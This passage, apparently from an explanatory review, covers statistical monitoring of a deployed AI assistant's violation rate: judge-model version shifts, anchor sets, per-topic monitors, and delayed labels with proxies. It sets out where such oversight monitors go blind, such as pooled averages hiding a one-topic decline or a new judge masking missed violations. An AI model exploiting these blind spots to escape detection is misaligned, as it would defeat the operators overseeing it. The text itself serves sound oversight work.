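The z-test's detections mean very little. On HelpSteer2 it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of the 60 streams and after it in the other 44, but it would have raised one in most of them even without the change. Page-Hinkley caught the change on HelpSteer2 no more often than it raised false alarms, so its alarms there were effectively uninformative. It did much better with the stricter instructions, catching 65% of those changes on HelpSteer2 and all of them on TL;DR. The e-process's 97% is 58 streams rather than the earlier 60, probably because two of its alarms came before the change.

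### The same average from a different judge

A monitor that tracks only the average gap can miss a serious change in the judge. Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers are violations, and a new judge misses half of them but flags 1% of the harmless answers. The measured violation rate stays at almost 2%, although about half of the flagged answers are now harmless. If the true rate later doubles to 4%, the measured rate rises only to about 3%.

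Anchors that resemble everyday traffic wouldn't reveal this, because 200 of them would include only about four violations. If half the anchors are violations instead, the share the judge flags falls from 50% to about 25%. The overseer should therefore include many violations in the anchor set and track missed violations and false flags separately.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that updating a judge model can change how it scores research proposals. A new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. A new version of Gemma was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could restore the old scores. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls before using it. If it gives nearly every item the same score, the overseer should reject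 it. If it ranks items differently from the old judge, the overseer should keep the old judge or score everything again. If only the average score has moved, recalibrating is enough.

Anchors are less reliable for measuring the size of a change. The new Gemma judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on other proposals. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, the difference was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on other proposals. The type of material also matters, since the Mistral judge that failed on proposals could still tell good code from bad. Zhang and Yang therefore advise choosing anchors of the same kind as the material the judge will score.

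Human labels can also go out of date. If the operator decides to allow doses printed on official package leaflets and updates the judge's instructions to match, its verdicts on those answers will no longer match the old labels. The anchor monitor may then raise an alarm even though the judge is working as the operator intends. The overseer therefore has to relabel the affected anchors and calculate a new starting gap.

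### A decline confined to one topic

Even with a reliable judge, a main monitor that pools all topics can miss a decline in one of them. Li's monitor tolerates a fall of 0.05 in the average score. If a topic makes up a tenth of all items, its own average can fall by 0.5, half of the scale, before the overall average falls by 0.05. Until then, the overall average is still within tolerance, so collecting more data doesn't help the pooled monitor detect the decline.

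Li tested this with a decline in the helpfulness of creative writing, one of six topics in HelpSteer2. The inexpensive judge overrated the worse answers, so the evidence had to come from the strong judge. When the strong judge scored 20% of items, separate monitors for each topic caught the milder of two declines in half of the streams, and at 30% they caught it in nearly three-quarters. A single monitor that pooled the topics never caught it at either rate. The separate monitors need a higher threshold to keep the overall false-alarm probability the same, but this adds little delay.

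The assistant's overseer would benefit in the same way. If the medical violation rate doubles from 11% to 22%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 3.1%. From the same set of answers, a monitor that uses only the medical ones, about one in ten, then gathers almost twice as much evidence as a pooled monitor. Li pools the anchor monitor across topics, however, assuming that a changed judge usually changes everywhere, so the anchor monitor could miss a judge that has become worse only at medical questions.

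### When labels come late or never

Sometimes the true outcome is known only much later. A bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer complains weeks afterward, and doctors may wait years to find out whether a prediction was right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the blind period. If labels for the assistant's answers took 30 days to arrive, a CUSUM that needs 410 answers to detect a doubled violation rate would detect it after about 34 days instead of four.

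Labels that arrive gradually can also be misleading. If users report half of the harmful answers within ten days and the rest within two months, the latest answers always look safer than they are. The overseer should compare answers at the same age. To compare this month with last month, for example, it can count only the reports made within ten days of each answer.

In the meantime, an overseer has to use proxies, signals that may be related to the outcome. Solozobov lists seven kinds, including changes in the inputs, changes in the model's scores, the model's own uncertainty and disagreement between models. A test of three of these kinds on about 590,000 card transactions detected every artificial change that involved the inputs, but none that changed only how the transactions related to fraud. No method based only on inputs could have detected those changes, because the inputs looked the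 same.

Estimating accuracy from a model's stated confidence doesn't solve this problem. The method assumes that the model is right about 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Solozobov notes that the resulting estimates are typically too high once the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. Most monitoring has the same weakness. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry practice, found only two sources that monitored such changes and concluded that existing methods are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether they matter.

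A proxy alarm is therefore a good reason to get human labels for recent answers, but a poor reason to revise the estimated violation rate. The overseer may need only a few labels if an AI judge scores the rest. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for question answering, and a more accurate judge gave a tighter bound on the error rate. But the overseer should still have people label some answers even when every proxy is steady. If regulators make a drug prescription-only, an answer that recommends a dose of it becomes a violation, although the users' questions, the assistant's answers and the scores from a judge that hasn't been told about the change all stay the same.
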